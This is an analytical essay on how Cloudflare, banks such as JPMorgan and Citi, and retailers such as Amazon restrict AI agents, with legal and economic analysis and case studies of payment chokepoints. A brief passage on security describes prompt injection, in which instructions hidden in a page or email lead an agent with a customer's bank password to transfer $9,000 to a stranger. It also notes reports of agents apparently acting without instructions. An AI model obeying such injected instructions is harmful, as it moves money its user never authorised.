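Most sites can't yet tell a careful issuer from a careless one, because they can't reliably tell that a visitor is an agent. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* cites a PYMNTS Intelligence finding that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic. This suggests that a careful issuer has little to offer a deployer in most of the market.

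Sites that use Cloudflare are better placed, because Cloudflare can judge operators for all of them. Lee and Becker write that more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, and they call losing trusted status across those domains "a deterrent with teeth". An operator that lies about its software risks losing access to all of them. It is harder to catch an operator that screens its customers poorly, because the signature a site receives identifies the platform and not the customer.

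The conditions for issuers to weaken their checks are therefore mostly in place for claims about whom an agent acts for, but only partly for claims about which software it is. Issuers may not have weakened any checks yet. None of those described here has announced dropping one to win deployers, and several are too new to have had many checks to drop.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that the design makes Cloudflare both the judge and the gateway, which suits its business better than it suits an open web. A single large judge can prevent a race to the bottom among the operators it lists, but it could also be needlessly strict, as the dominant rating agencies sometimes were.

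### When an agent can choose not to identify itself

Agents don't have to use cloudflare.pay, but a merchant can require them to identify themselves before doing business. Cloudflare says an unidentified agent, like a person using a VPN (a service that hides a user's internet address), isn't necessarily untrustworthy but has more to prove.

Whether an agent gains by identifying itself depends on how the site treats declared agents and how well it detects undeclared ones. If a site blocks every declared agent and catches one in three undeclared agents, an agent can get in only by not identifying itself, and it will succeed two times out of three. If the site admits declared agents, an agent does better to identify itself, even when detection is poor. Shopify rewards agents that identify themselves by giving signed requests higher rate limits.

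An identity check that agents can skip can't limit them unless there is also a reward for identifying themselves or a good way to catch those that don't. Some companies are working on detection methods that can apply to agents that haven't identified themselves. Verdict describes Cloudflare's Precursor, which looks for automated behaviour across a visitor's whole session, and Mastercard is testing a score that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a payment.

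Meta changed how its agent Muse approaches websites within months of launching it in September 2026. At launch, the company's engineers wrote that websites would see Muse's visits as the user's own activity, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*. Amazon then blocked Muse, and by mid-November Muse was looking for a Poppy file first on every site it visited. This order of events suggests that refusals can push an agent's maker towards identifying its agent, but Meta may have planned Poppy before anyone blocked Muse. On sites without a Poppy file, Muse presumably still works as it did before.

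Anonymous agents cause the most trouble when a business gives something away, because one person can run dozens of agents and each could claim a free trial. Search Engine Journal therefore advises businesses to ask an agent for the same identity they would ask of a person before granting a trial or discount. It also advises them to serve an undeclared agent under the usual limits if it otherwise behaves like a single shopper.

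Compulsory identification could shut out small operators and people with good reasons for privacy along with the fraudsters. Lee and Becker concede that their system might not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". Anonymous tokens might prevent some of this exclusion, although they would favour people already known to a participating site.

### Cloudflare's new settings for pages with ads

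Cloudflare has become stricter about agents when it controls access to other companies' websites. In July 2026 it announced that from 15 September it would block agents by default on new domains' pages that display ads. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page. An agent that summarizes a lamp review for its user doesn't look at the ads that pay for the review.

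By September Cloudflare was calling its settings for crawlers and agents "proposed recommended settings". For new sites with ads, it recommends allowing search crawlers, refusing AI training and blocking agents on the pages that carry ads. For all other new sites, it recommends allowing search, training and agents. Owners can change the settings at any time. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* and PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* both describe the block on ad pages as a default. The difference between a default and a recommendation matters little if most owners accept what Cloudflare suggests.

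The change also affected older sites that had used either blocking option under Cloudflare's previous switch for AI bots. These sites now block agents on pages with ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. An agent looking for a lamp might therefore be able to visit every shop but not read many of the reviews.

Honest agents may be blocked the most, because a signed agent is easy to recognize, while an agent that passes for a person can still read the page. On these pages, Cloudflare's setting works against the aim Lee and Becker describe, which is to give honest operators more access.

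Cloudflare treated the large search companies more gently than agents. Its July plan would have blocked the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft on sites that refuse AI training, because those crawlers collect pages for both search and training. In September it let them continue crawling for search, provided the companies met four conditions or committed to deadlines for meeting them. One condition was a way for sites to opt out of AI summaries. Fewer than 1% of site owners on Cloudflare block search crawlers, so few of them would have welcomed a rule that reduced their visitors from search. Agents don't yet bring most sites enough business for Cloudflare to treat them the same way. If that changes, site owners may well ask Cloudflare to relax the block on agents too.

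### Does the direction depend on who pays?

While preparing these blocks, Cloudflare was also making it easier for agents to sign up for its hosting. That fits the earlier contrast between hosting, which deployers pay for, and bot control, which site owners pay for.

The September settings allow a closer test of whether payment by site owners always leads to strictness, because site owners are the customers in every case. Cloudflare recommends blocking agents only where they threaten the owner's income, and it leaves other sites open, as most of their owners already do. Its strictness therefore seems to depend on what the paying customer wants, which isn't always more blocking.

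The case is harder when Cloudflare's customers are on opposite sides. Deployers pay for its Browser Rendering service, which runs browsers for agents, and those agents may visit sites that pay Cloudflare to manage bots. Lee reports that Cloudflare always gives this traffic a bot score of 1, the score for visitors that are certainly automated. Cloudflare could have helped the deployers by letting its browser pass for a person, but it chose to protect the site owners, whose trust its bot-control business needs.

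Cloudflare's interest in paid access may also have influenced the decision. It is developing ways for sites to charge agents and plans to provide the wallets that agents would pay from, and a block gives agents a reason to pay. But that motive would apply equally to sites without ads, which Cloudflare recommends leaving open.

Some websites block agents unintentionally. Walmart works with Meta on Muse, yet Walmart's human-verification checks interrupted Muse's shopping sessions. Walmart told reporters it hadn't intended this. Zillow, a property website, has acknowledged that its defences against scraping sometimes stop agents that it permits. Treating every blocked agent as evidence of stricter policy would therefore overstate how many companies had chosen to be strict.

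All of this evidence about who pays comes from one company. A better test would compare several bot-control services that have no hosting business to see whether they also relax their blocks for customers who profit from agents.

### Changing issuers and changing bot-control services

A deployer can get a new agent identity with little effort. Creating a key takes a few commands, and a Poppy agent needs no registration. The deployer's standing is harder to move between providers, since an operator that Cloudflare has accepted must register again with Fingerprint.

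Many issuers could vouch for an agent, but sites don't accept them all, so fewer are real substitutes for one another. No reliable figures exist for each issuer's share of agent identities, but acceptance gives a rough idea of who has an advantage. Help Net Security reported that Muse had more than 5 million downloads by the end of September and that Shopify was activating storefronts for agents for more than a million merchants. Poppy's backers can therefore offer it to users and merchants at once, which a start-up with a more careful check can't do.

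Issuers bear little of the loss when an agent they vouched for does harm. Web Bot Auth doesn't require Cloudflare or Browserbase to repay a shop that a signed agent has cheated. They mainly risk their reputation, and that risk is small as long as most sites don't know which issuer vouched for an agent.

A site's owner can switch bot-control services, but the deployer of an agent visiting the site can't. A small site can move from Cloudflare to a rival, though it may have to replace its hosting, security settings and traffic rules at the same time. Cloudflare says it serves more than 20% of web domains, but that figure counts a hobby blog the same as a national retailer, so it isn't a share of traffic, sales or the bot-control market. If Cloudflare blocked an agent on every site it serves, the agent could still reach nearly four-fifths of domains, though not necessarily the ones it needs.

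A bot-control service loses customers if it lets in too many harmful bots or blocks too many buyers. Website owners notice the harmful bots more easily, because fraud and overloaded servers leave a record. Sales lost by blocking agents usually don't appear in the owners' accounts, so the service risks less by being too strict than by being too lenient.

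## Why banks and some retailers shut agents out

In the autumn of 2026, several large US companies made it harder for agents to use their services, or disclosed that they already had. Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September, and a week later it ranked first among free apps in Apple's US App Store. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September. In October, news emerged that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Charles Schwab and Morgan Stanley were restricting agents' access to customers' accounts. If competition pushed every provider to loosen its limits, these companies should have tried to attract Muse's users instead.

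### Amazon's block on Muse

Muse uses a service's programming interface if there is one and otherwise visits the website through a browser, according to The Paypers (2026). The browser runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's phone or laptop. Muse asks the user to confirm purchases and other sensitive actions, and a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta set these limits itself, so a shop that admits Muse has to trust Meta to enforce them.

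Amazon asked Meta to keep its AI agent, Muse, off Amazon's site, and Meta refused, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Amazon then blocked Muse and began showing its users a message that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) gives Amazon's three reasons: Meta had never told Amazon that Muse would use Amazon's store, Muse didn't identify itself, and it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta has said that Muse can use the passwords in its secure storage but can't see them.

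Amazon couldn't add Muse to its robots.txt file because Meta hadn't published a name for it. Search Engine Journal found that on 22 September the file disallowed 99 named agents from the whole site. Agents that identify themselves are the easiest to refuse, as on Cloudflare's ad pages.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which usually have an agreement with the restaurants they order from. Its own Buy for Me agent, which buys from other brands' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Other companies have also refused agents, including Delta and Yelp (National Law Review, 2026) and eBay, whose user agreement bans "buy-for-me agents" (Rinehart, *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, 2026).

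### What each bank bars

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts on 13 October that the bank wouldn't let in just any outside agent. He was answering a question about rogue agents, and he also said he was "not against agents or for agents", according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). Cybernews reported that the bank confirmed the same day that it was already blocking outside agents. The dates in this table therefore show when each company spoke publicly or changed its terms, not necessarily when it began to refuse agents.

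| Company | Date in 2026 | What it bars | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Third parties logging in with a customer's credentials | Read-only data through companies such as Plaid |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Free access to deposits, until it settles who is liable for agents' payments | Read-only data through authorized connections |
| Citigroup | 16 October | Agents logging in to accounts or transacting on its digital platforms | Limited read-only data through certain connecting companies |
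| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Unauthorized agents logging in or moving money | Controlled connections for reading information, still in development |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Nothing outright, though it may block particular tools | Agents acting in accounts, at the customer's risk |

Morgan Stanley has also blocked third-party agents from its platforms, Reuters reported on 22 October.

Press summaries differ on which large institutions refuse agents' logins. National Law Review lists four, including Wells Fargo, which doesn't refuse them. PYMNTS also lists four, but with Bank of America instead of Wells Fargo. Bank of America is hard to classify because its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, described a temporary limit. He told CNBC that the bank was working with AI companies to make sure a person authorizes any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents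 From Customer Accounts*.

JPMorgan Chase's own documents are less strict about agents than the headlines suggest. The *Terms of use* for its public website allow an agent that identifies itself, labels its traffic and answers truthfully when asked whether it is human, unless the bank has told it to stay out. The ban that a spokeswoman described to CNBC applies to logging in with a customer's credentials. An agent could therefore read the bank's public pages and get account data through Plaid without breaking the rules, but it couldn't pay a bill.

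Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came from the customer. The bank has no duty to monitor what agents do. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report, customers must withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep proof that they did and show it if the bank asks. They remain liable until the bank has been notified. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carried on.

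The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for unwanted transactions by people they had authorized. The November terms apply much the same rule to software, so they don't show that Wells Fargo loosened a limit to attract people who use agents. Other banks then became stricter. PNC's new agreement, effective in December, prohibits agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

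### Security and liability

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password so that it can check whether a $900 rent payment has cleared. The agent can now also send $9,000 to a stranger, and the bank's records would show an ordinary login. Someone could cause that payment through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. With a read-only connection, the same trick might expose her balance but couldn't move her money. The banks thus have a sound security reason to let agents read data but not log in with customers' passwords.

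The banks have published little evidence of actual harm. Axios reported on 22 October that banks had detected agents calling customer service centres or apparently acting without instructions. Gulf News points out that no report has confirmed a customer's loss, and Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had seen no rogue agents on its systems. Schwab blocks Muse and other unauthorized agents 10 to 20 times a week, according to National Law Review, or dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, has called the numbers small, and either figure is small for a large broker. The banks appear to have acted on a foreseeable risk, which is reasonable when a single mistake could empty an account.

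Banks also don't know who would have to pay for such a mistake. In November Citi told customers they are responsible for what third-party agents do in their accounts, even if someone hacks the agent. The new terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. JPMorgan has made a similar change to its terms.

JPMorgan and Citi changed their terms and still refuse agents, though such terms were apparently enough for Wells Fargo. This suggests that avoiding payment for agents' mistakes may not be their only concern. They may also doubt that the terms would hold up, because consumer protection law can override a contract, or expect customers who lose their savings to blame the bank whatever the terms say. According to The Paypers (2026), regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, which gives banks another reason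 to be cautious.

### The deposits at stake

Agents could also cost banks a lot of money by doing what customers want. US checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move households' cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 in checking would gain $320 to $490 a year.

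JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. If they had to pay 3% on all of it, the cost would be:

$1.6 trillion × 3% = $48 billion a year

The Paypers puts the figure at $47 billion, presumably because the deposits total slightly less than $1.6 trillion before rounding. That amount is close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings.

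The calculation gives the most the banks could lose at that rate. They should expect to lose less, because customers need some cash on hand to pay bills, and some of the deposits belong to businesses that wouldn't give a consumer agent control of them. If a quarter of the money started earning 3%, it would cost the banks $12 billion.

JPMorgan is already testing its own similar service, Smart Cash. The tool forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The bank evidently doesn't object to software moving customers' cash, but with Smart Cash it controls both the security and where the money can go.

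Wells Fargo is the main evidence that the risk of losing deposits does not fully explain why banks shut agents out. It lets agents in, even though it is one of the three banks in the calculation. It can still block particular tools, so it may be waiting to see if deposits leave before deciding whether to shut agents out.

JPMorgan may also want to be paid for access, and a refusal can be an opening position in a negotiation. Its 2025 dispute with Plaid over customer data ended in a paid agreement, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

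The banks' later choices could reveal which motive matters most. If banks give agents their own credentials, with spending caps and a record of every action, a bank mainly worried about security could then let agents transfer money to a customer's savings account at another bank. One that mainly wanted to keep deposits might still refuse those transfers, even if it let agents pay bills.

### Limits that protect a company's own income

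Amazon also has advertising income to protect, which exceeded $68 billion in 2025. That income depends on people looking at Amazon's pages, and an agent searching for the cheapest desk lamp has no need to look at sponsored listings. Amazon also launched its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, in May 2026. Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon sued over a similar agent, claims the suit was an attempt to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

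The earlier condition for relaxing a limit left out this kind of loss. With it included, a provider relaxes a limit if:

margin on customers gained > provider's share of the harm × total added harm + provider's own lost income

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that admitting agents would bring a bank $2 billion in margin and cause $1 billion in fraud, of which the bank would pay a fifth. The bank would gain $1.8 billion by admitting them. If the agents also moved enough cash to cost it $5 billion in interest, it would lose $3.2 billion instead. Even if better security eliminated the fraud, the bank would lose $3 billion by admitting agents, so it would still refuse them.

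A limit like this can last longer than one that protects strangers, because the provider bears the whole cost of relaxing it. The bank in the example would need a margin above $5.2 billion to admit agents, compared with $0.2 billion if it lost no deposits by doing so.

A provider has the most reason to block agents that threaten its income, and these aren't necessarily the ones that do the most harm. An agent that reliably finds a customer the best savings rate helps her but costs her bank money. One that pays the wrong bill may cost the bank almost nothing if the bank's terms make her liable. An agent that ignores sponsored products threatens Amazon's advertising income more than one that chooses badly among them.

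These limits also depend on how much income a company could lose to agents. A small bank that already pays 4% on savings has few low-interest deposits to lose and could gain from agents that move cash out of JPMorgan, so it should be more willing to admit them than the largest banks are.

### Retailers that admit what Amazon refuses

Some of Amazon's rivals have let agents in. During the dispute over Muse, Shopify confirmed that the agent would be able to complete purchases through its platform. Walmart works with Meta on Muse. Rinehart notes that Walmart, Target, Etsy, Wayfair and Shopify helped Google develop its commerce protocol for agents, and that most retailers haven't followed eBay in banning agents.

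This fits the earlier prediction that companies with smaller market shares gain more from being the first to relax a limit. Shopify earns money when its merchants sell, and an order from Muse might otherwise have gone to Amazon. Advertising can't explain the whole difference between the retailers, since Walmart sells ads too. Walmart may value extra online orders more than Amazon does.

A person may still approve each of these Shopify purchases, because Muse asks its users to confirm them. But if that confirmation has replaced Shopify's own check, Meta now controls the limit, and Shopify has to rely on a company that wants its agent to be convenient.

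Refusing agents has probably cost Amazon little so far. TechCentral.ie expects the block to have little effect on Amazon's total sales because people still rarely buy through agents. A shopper who finds Muse blocked can also finish the order herself, so Amazon loses the sale only if she would rather buy elsewhere.

Not all financial companies have refused Muse either. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks as saying that American Express is an authorized connection in the app and that users can grant, limit and revoke its access. But opening an account at a new bank and moving bills and wages to it takes much more work than buying a lamp from another shop, so a bank can refuse agents for longer than a shop can before many customers leave.

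Few customers yet have a reason to leave a bank or retailer that blocks agents. Realtid reports that Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, told Wired that most people don't know what agents are, let alone use them. PYMNTS found that 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment credentials. The autumn's refusals are strong evidence that not every provider is racing to admit agents, but they don't show that banks would keep refusing if a quarter of their customers wanted to use agents.

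Some AI companies have adapted to what banks allow. Google's Gemini now has a read-only feature for analysing spending, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November, according to TechRadar. For now, these companies are offering a more limited product instead of steering customers to a more permissive bank.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon relied on its terms of use against Muse partly because it had just lost a stronger legal option. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop for the user. Amazon had already told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Comet's assistant accessed the store anyway, without the label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

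Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The order never took full effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the anti-hacking law to agents.

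The decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a lamp, the assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the court's opinion on FindLaw, concludes that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

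Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade them either. They called its evidence of security risks weak and noted that only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's. This makes security look less convincing as Amazon's main reason for this refusal, though it doesn't prove that agents like Comet are safe. On 10 September the court denied Amazon's request for a rehearing.

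The court said its ruling doesn't affect Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service, and it didn't order Amazon to admit anyone. Amazon can still block agents it detects. It can also try other legal claims against an agent's maker, since the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

Each of these grounds has a weakness. Search Engine Journal points out that Amazon's terms bind the shopper, not Meta. To enforce them, Amazon might have to suspend its own customers, which would lose it more business than suing a rival. Technical blocks work only on agents that Amazon can recognize.

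The anti-hacking law might still apply to Muse. The judges based their August decision on how Comet works and left open cases in which an AI company has more control over the agent. Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine instead of the user's computer. If Meta operates that machine, Amazon could argue that Meta's computers access its store directly, which Perplexity's did not. But a court might still decide that the user is the one shopping.

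### The case for a right to use an agent

People already hire personal shoppers and travel agents, and the economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas argue that they should be allowed to use software in the same way. In their proposal, which Rinehart discusses, a user has the right to an agent that meets four conditions:

- It works through the user's own browser and credentials.
- It acts only at the user's direction.
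- It identifies itself as an AI agent acting for a specific user.
- It collects no more data than the transaction requires.

This right would be most useful against limits that protect a company's own income. A bank could still require an agent to identify itself, but it couldn't refuse an agent for finding a better interest rate. The Ninth Circuit gave the idea some support when it said that keeping Comet out of Amazon's store would impair consumer choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains that the Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking laws.

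Rinehart considers such a right premature because the government would have to override private contracts, and companies would have to rebuild their systems before anyone had agreed on standards. He also questions the comparison with a human shopper, since a person can visit only so many shops in a day, while a user can run many copies of an agent at once. He adds that human travel agents have legal duties to their clients. These objections count against requiring every site to admit every agent immediately, but they are weaker against a right that starts with a few kinds of transaction and limits how fast agents can act.

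Neither of the agents Amazon fought would have met the four conditions. Comet worked in the user's browser but didn't identify itself to Amazon. Muse didn't identify itself at launch either, and it used its own browser. Amazon could therefore have refused both even if the right had existed, at least until their makers changed them.

The first condition also conflicts with the banks' best argument, because an agent that uses a customer's password can do everything the customer can. Sacks, who wants banks to support users' agents, partly accepts this. He calls read-only access a sensible interim step and says banks should be careful about allowing full access through a customer's credentials.

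ABC Money reports that Theo Wasserberg of Embat, a financial technology company, proposes giving agents a mandate like those that businesses give to employees who use their bank accounts. The customer would specify what the agent can see and do, and the bank would enforce those limits. Wells Fargo already offers something similar for people, letting a customer give a family member or bookkeeper a separate login and restrict it to viewing the account. If the bank offered agents the same kind of login, a customer could let one pay her electricity bill without giving it access to her savings.

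## How many providers must refuse before a limit holds

JPMorgan Chase doesn't need other banks' cooperation to keep an agent out of a customer's account, because no other bank can move the money in it. A web host that refuses the same agent may have no effect, because the deployer can try another host. An infrastructure layer is a chokepoint if a few providers can stop an activity by refusing to support it. That depends less on the size of those providers than on what the remaining ones do.

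### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a layer has n providers, each refuses a given agent with probability q, and they decide independently. They all refuse with probability qⁿ, so the chance that at least one accepts is:

1 − qⁿ

If each provider refuses 95% of the time, an agent has a 14% chance of finding a willing one among three providers, 64% among 20 and 99% among 100. To cut that chance to 5%, each provider would have to refuse 98.3% of the time if there were three. If there were 20, each would have to refuse 99.7% of the time, which leaves almost no room for an oversight or a disagreement about policy.

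An agent that needs several layers must find a willing provider in each one. If three layers have 3, 20 and 100 providers, and each provider refuses 95% of the time, the agent succeeds about 9% of the time (0.143 × 0.642 × 0.994). Nearly all of the protection comes from the layers with 3 and 20 providers. The table shows how the result changes if the providers in one layer refuse 99% of the time.

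| Layer that becomes stricter | Companies that have to change | Agent's chance of getting through all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.1% |
| The one with 3 providers | 3 | 1.9% |
| The one with 20 providers | 20 | 2.6% |
| The one with 100 providers | 100 | 5.8% |

Someone who wants a limit to hold should look for the layer with the fewest providers among those the activity can't do without. If only three companies provide that layer, persuading all three does more than persuading a hundred companies in a layer with many providers.

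### What the formula leaves out

Providers rarely decide independently. They may buy the same blacklist, follow the same card network's rules or read the same news story. In each row of the next table, 20 providers refuse 95% of agents on average.

| How the 20 providers decide | Chance that an agent finds a willing one |
|---|---|
| A shared blacklist stops 80% of agents everywhere, and each provider separately refuses three-quarters of the rest | 20% |
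| Each provider separately refuses 95% of agents | 64% |
| Nineteen providers refuse every agent and one accepts every agent | 100% |

Competition pushes a layer towards the last row, because the twentieth provider can win business from the agents that the other 19 refuse. A survey that reported only the average refusal rate would not show this.

The formula also assumes that each provider decides only once. If providers judge each application separately, an agent that applies five times to each of three providers, instead of once, raises its chance of success from 14% to 54%.

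A provider willing to serve agents that others refuse may not have room for all of them. If 10,000 agents need a new provider and the only lax one can take 500, the limit still holds for 95% of them. A host can usually add capacity quickly, but a merchant's bank has more trouble because each risky customer adds to the chargebacks it may have to cover.

The other party to a transaction may also refuse to deal with a lax provider. If a shop recognizes only three of 20 identity issuers, the other 17 are no use to an agent that wants to buy there. For that shop, n is 3, and the chance falls from 64% to 14%. A lax provider's suppliers can also cut it off instead of pursuing its customers one by one. A host needs network connections, for example, and a merchant's bank needs a card network.

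### Why market concentration misleads

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Four companies with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Three companies with about 32.3% each and a fourth with 3% score about 3,145, because squaring gives larger shares more weight.

The index makes the second market look easier to control, but the limit may be weaker there. If the 3% company can grow, it can admit an agent that the three large companies refuse, along with all the other customers they refuse. The index would show this only after those customers had moved.

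A low concentration score can also understate a small group's power to enforce a limit. Twenty hosts with 5% of the market each score only 500, but if all 20 take payments through the same processor, that processor may be able to impose a condition on every one of them.

Whether a limit holds depends on how many providers would take a refused customer, would be accepted by the parties that customer deals with, and could not easily be shut down by a supplier. Market shares don't measure this number, because they show only where customers are now. Researchers have come close to measuring it in a few trades where companies tried to cut off an activity.

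### Spam sellers had many hosts but few banks

Around 2010, much of the world's spam advertised online shops that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The senders earned a commission. Organizations called affiliate programs ran the shops, took the payments and arranged delivery.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced everything a sale advertised by spam depended on. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, had software visit the sites, and recorded which companies had registered and hosted them. They also placed more than 100 orders and, for 76 purchases, learned which bank had received the money for the seller.

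Each layer had a clear leader, but the leaders were not equally hard to replace.

| Service | Share of the largest provider | Alternatives | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Nearly 40% of advertised domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% of web servers | Thousands of hosting companies | Available on demand at low cost |
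| Merchant's bank | More than 60% of payments | Few banks willing to take such sellers | Days or weeks, plus fees and money held back |

Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. Thousands of banks could in principle have done so, but the 76 purchases went through only 13. Most banks wouldn't knowingly accept such risky merchants, so the merchants had very few real alternatives.

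The 95% figure assumes that all the shops in an affiliate program used the same bank, because the researchers couldn't buy from every site. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions. When they kept ordering for another four months, many programs still used the same banks. The programs that had switched mostly moved to other banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

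Levchenko and colleagues didn't expect the sellers' banks to cooperate, partly because the sales may have been legal where those banks were. They proposed that US card issuers refuse certain types of purchase processed by those banks. If a seller switched banks, a few test orders would identify the new one faster than the seller could find another. Banks willing to serve the sellers would then have little to offer them, because the buyers' card issuers would refuse the payments.

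Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks might not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Nobody had yet tried this on a large scale.

### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners and card networks soon tried to stop counterfeiters by putting pressure on their banks. When a site sold counterfeits of a company's products, the company could report an order to the card network. The network identified the seller's bank and told it to fix the problem or risk a fine.

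For about two years, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates and targets of about 170 complaints, so they could see what happened to an account after a complaint.

In all but a few cases, the account fell out of use within 30 days. The researchers then looked at the next order placed with the same program, and compared these cases with accounts that had fallen out of use without a known complaint.

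| Result of the next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but the last row shows that they hardly changed how often sales stopped altogether. That row combines two trades with different results. Among software sellers, sales stopped after 6 of 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of 44 without. Among medicine sellers, sales stopped after 4 of 32 accounts with complaints and 26 of 141 without, so complaints had no visible effect on whether those sellers kept selling.

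These numbers are small, and the brand owners didn't choose their targets at random. But other evidence also suggests the software trade suffered badly. In November 2011 one program told its partners that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. Members of underground forums wrote that the whole trade was ending.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference largely to persistence. One software maker complained about every program and then about each new account, so a bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble almost immediately. Complaints about medicines were less complete. The medicine trade was also larger, more profitable and more sophisticated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistence.

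A refusal can make a business much less profitable without ending it. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. Some sellers responded by checking their customers more strictly to screen out test purchases. One of their advertisers complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through.

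Some software sellers tried other payment methods, including PayPal and bitcoin, apparently without success. Buyers in 2012 wanted to use their cards. An unfamiliar payment method wouldn't be a barrier for an AI agent with a funded stablecoin wallet, so finding a method that buyers will use may be easier when the buyer is software. The seller would still have to find enough customers with such agents.

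Banks and payment companies have also proved important to services that knock websites offline for a fee. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied these services and concluded that interfering with their payments could limit the operators and make accepting money riskier. Google (2015) listed disrupting payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among its academic partners' successes. Neither account suggests that these trades disappeared.

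### Registrars closed doors and sellers used others

The same spam sellers needed domain names, and registrars refused them too. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured the effects of two attempts to cut them off.

In December 2009 the organization that manages China's .cn domains began requiring paper documents from applicants. The lowest price also rose, from an earlier promotional price of 1 yuan (about 15 cents) to 69 yuan (about $10). Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once. They kept using the names they already had for about six weeks, then switched to Russia's .ru. By then they were registering as many .ru names as they had .cn names, and the total volume of spam had not changed.

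The limit was a complete success for .cn because the spammers left, but it failed to reduce the amount of spam overall. Similarly, a provider that reports how many bad customers it has turned away may be describing the effect on its own service, while the public cares about the total amount of abuse.

The second attempt was narrower. In September 2010 eNom, one of the largest registrars, agreed to act on reports of illegal pharmacies from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com domains that spammers had used to advertise pharmacies. Of these, 1,223 were registered with eNom, which suspended 825, or 67%. Owners moved another 151 to other registrars, including 100 to a single registrar within three days.

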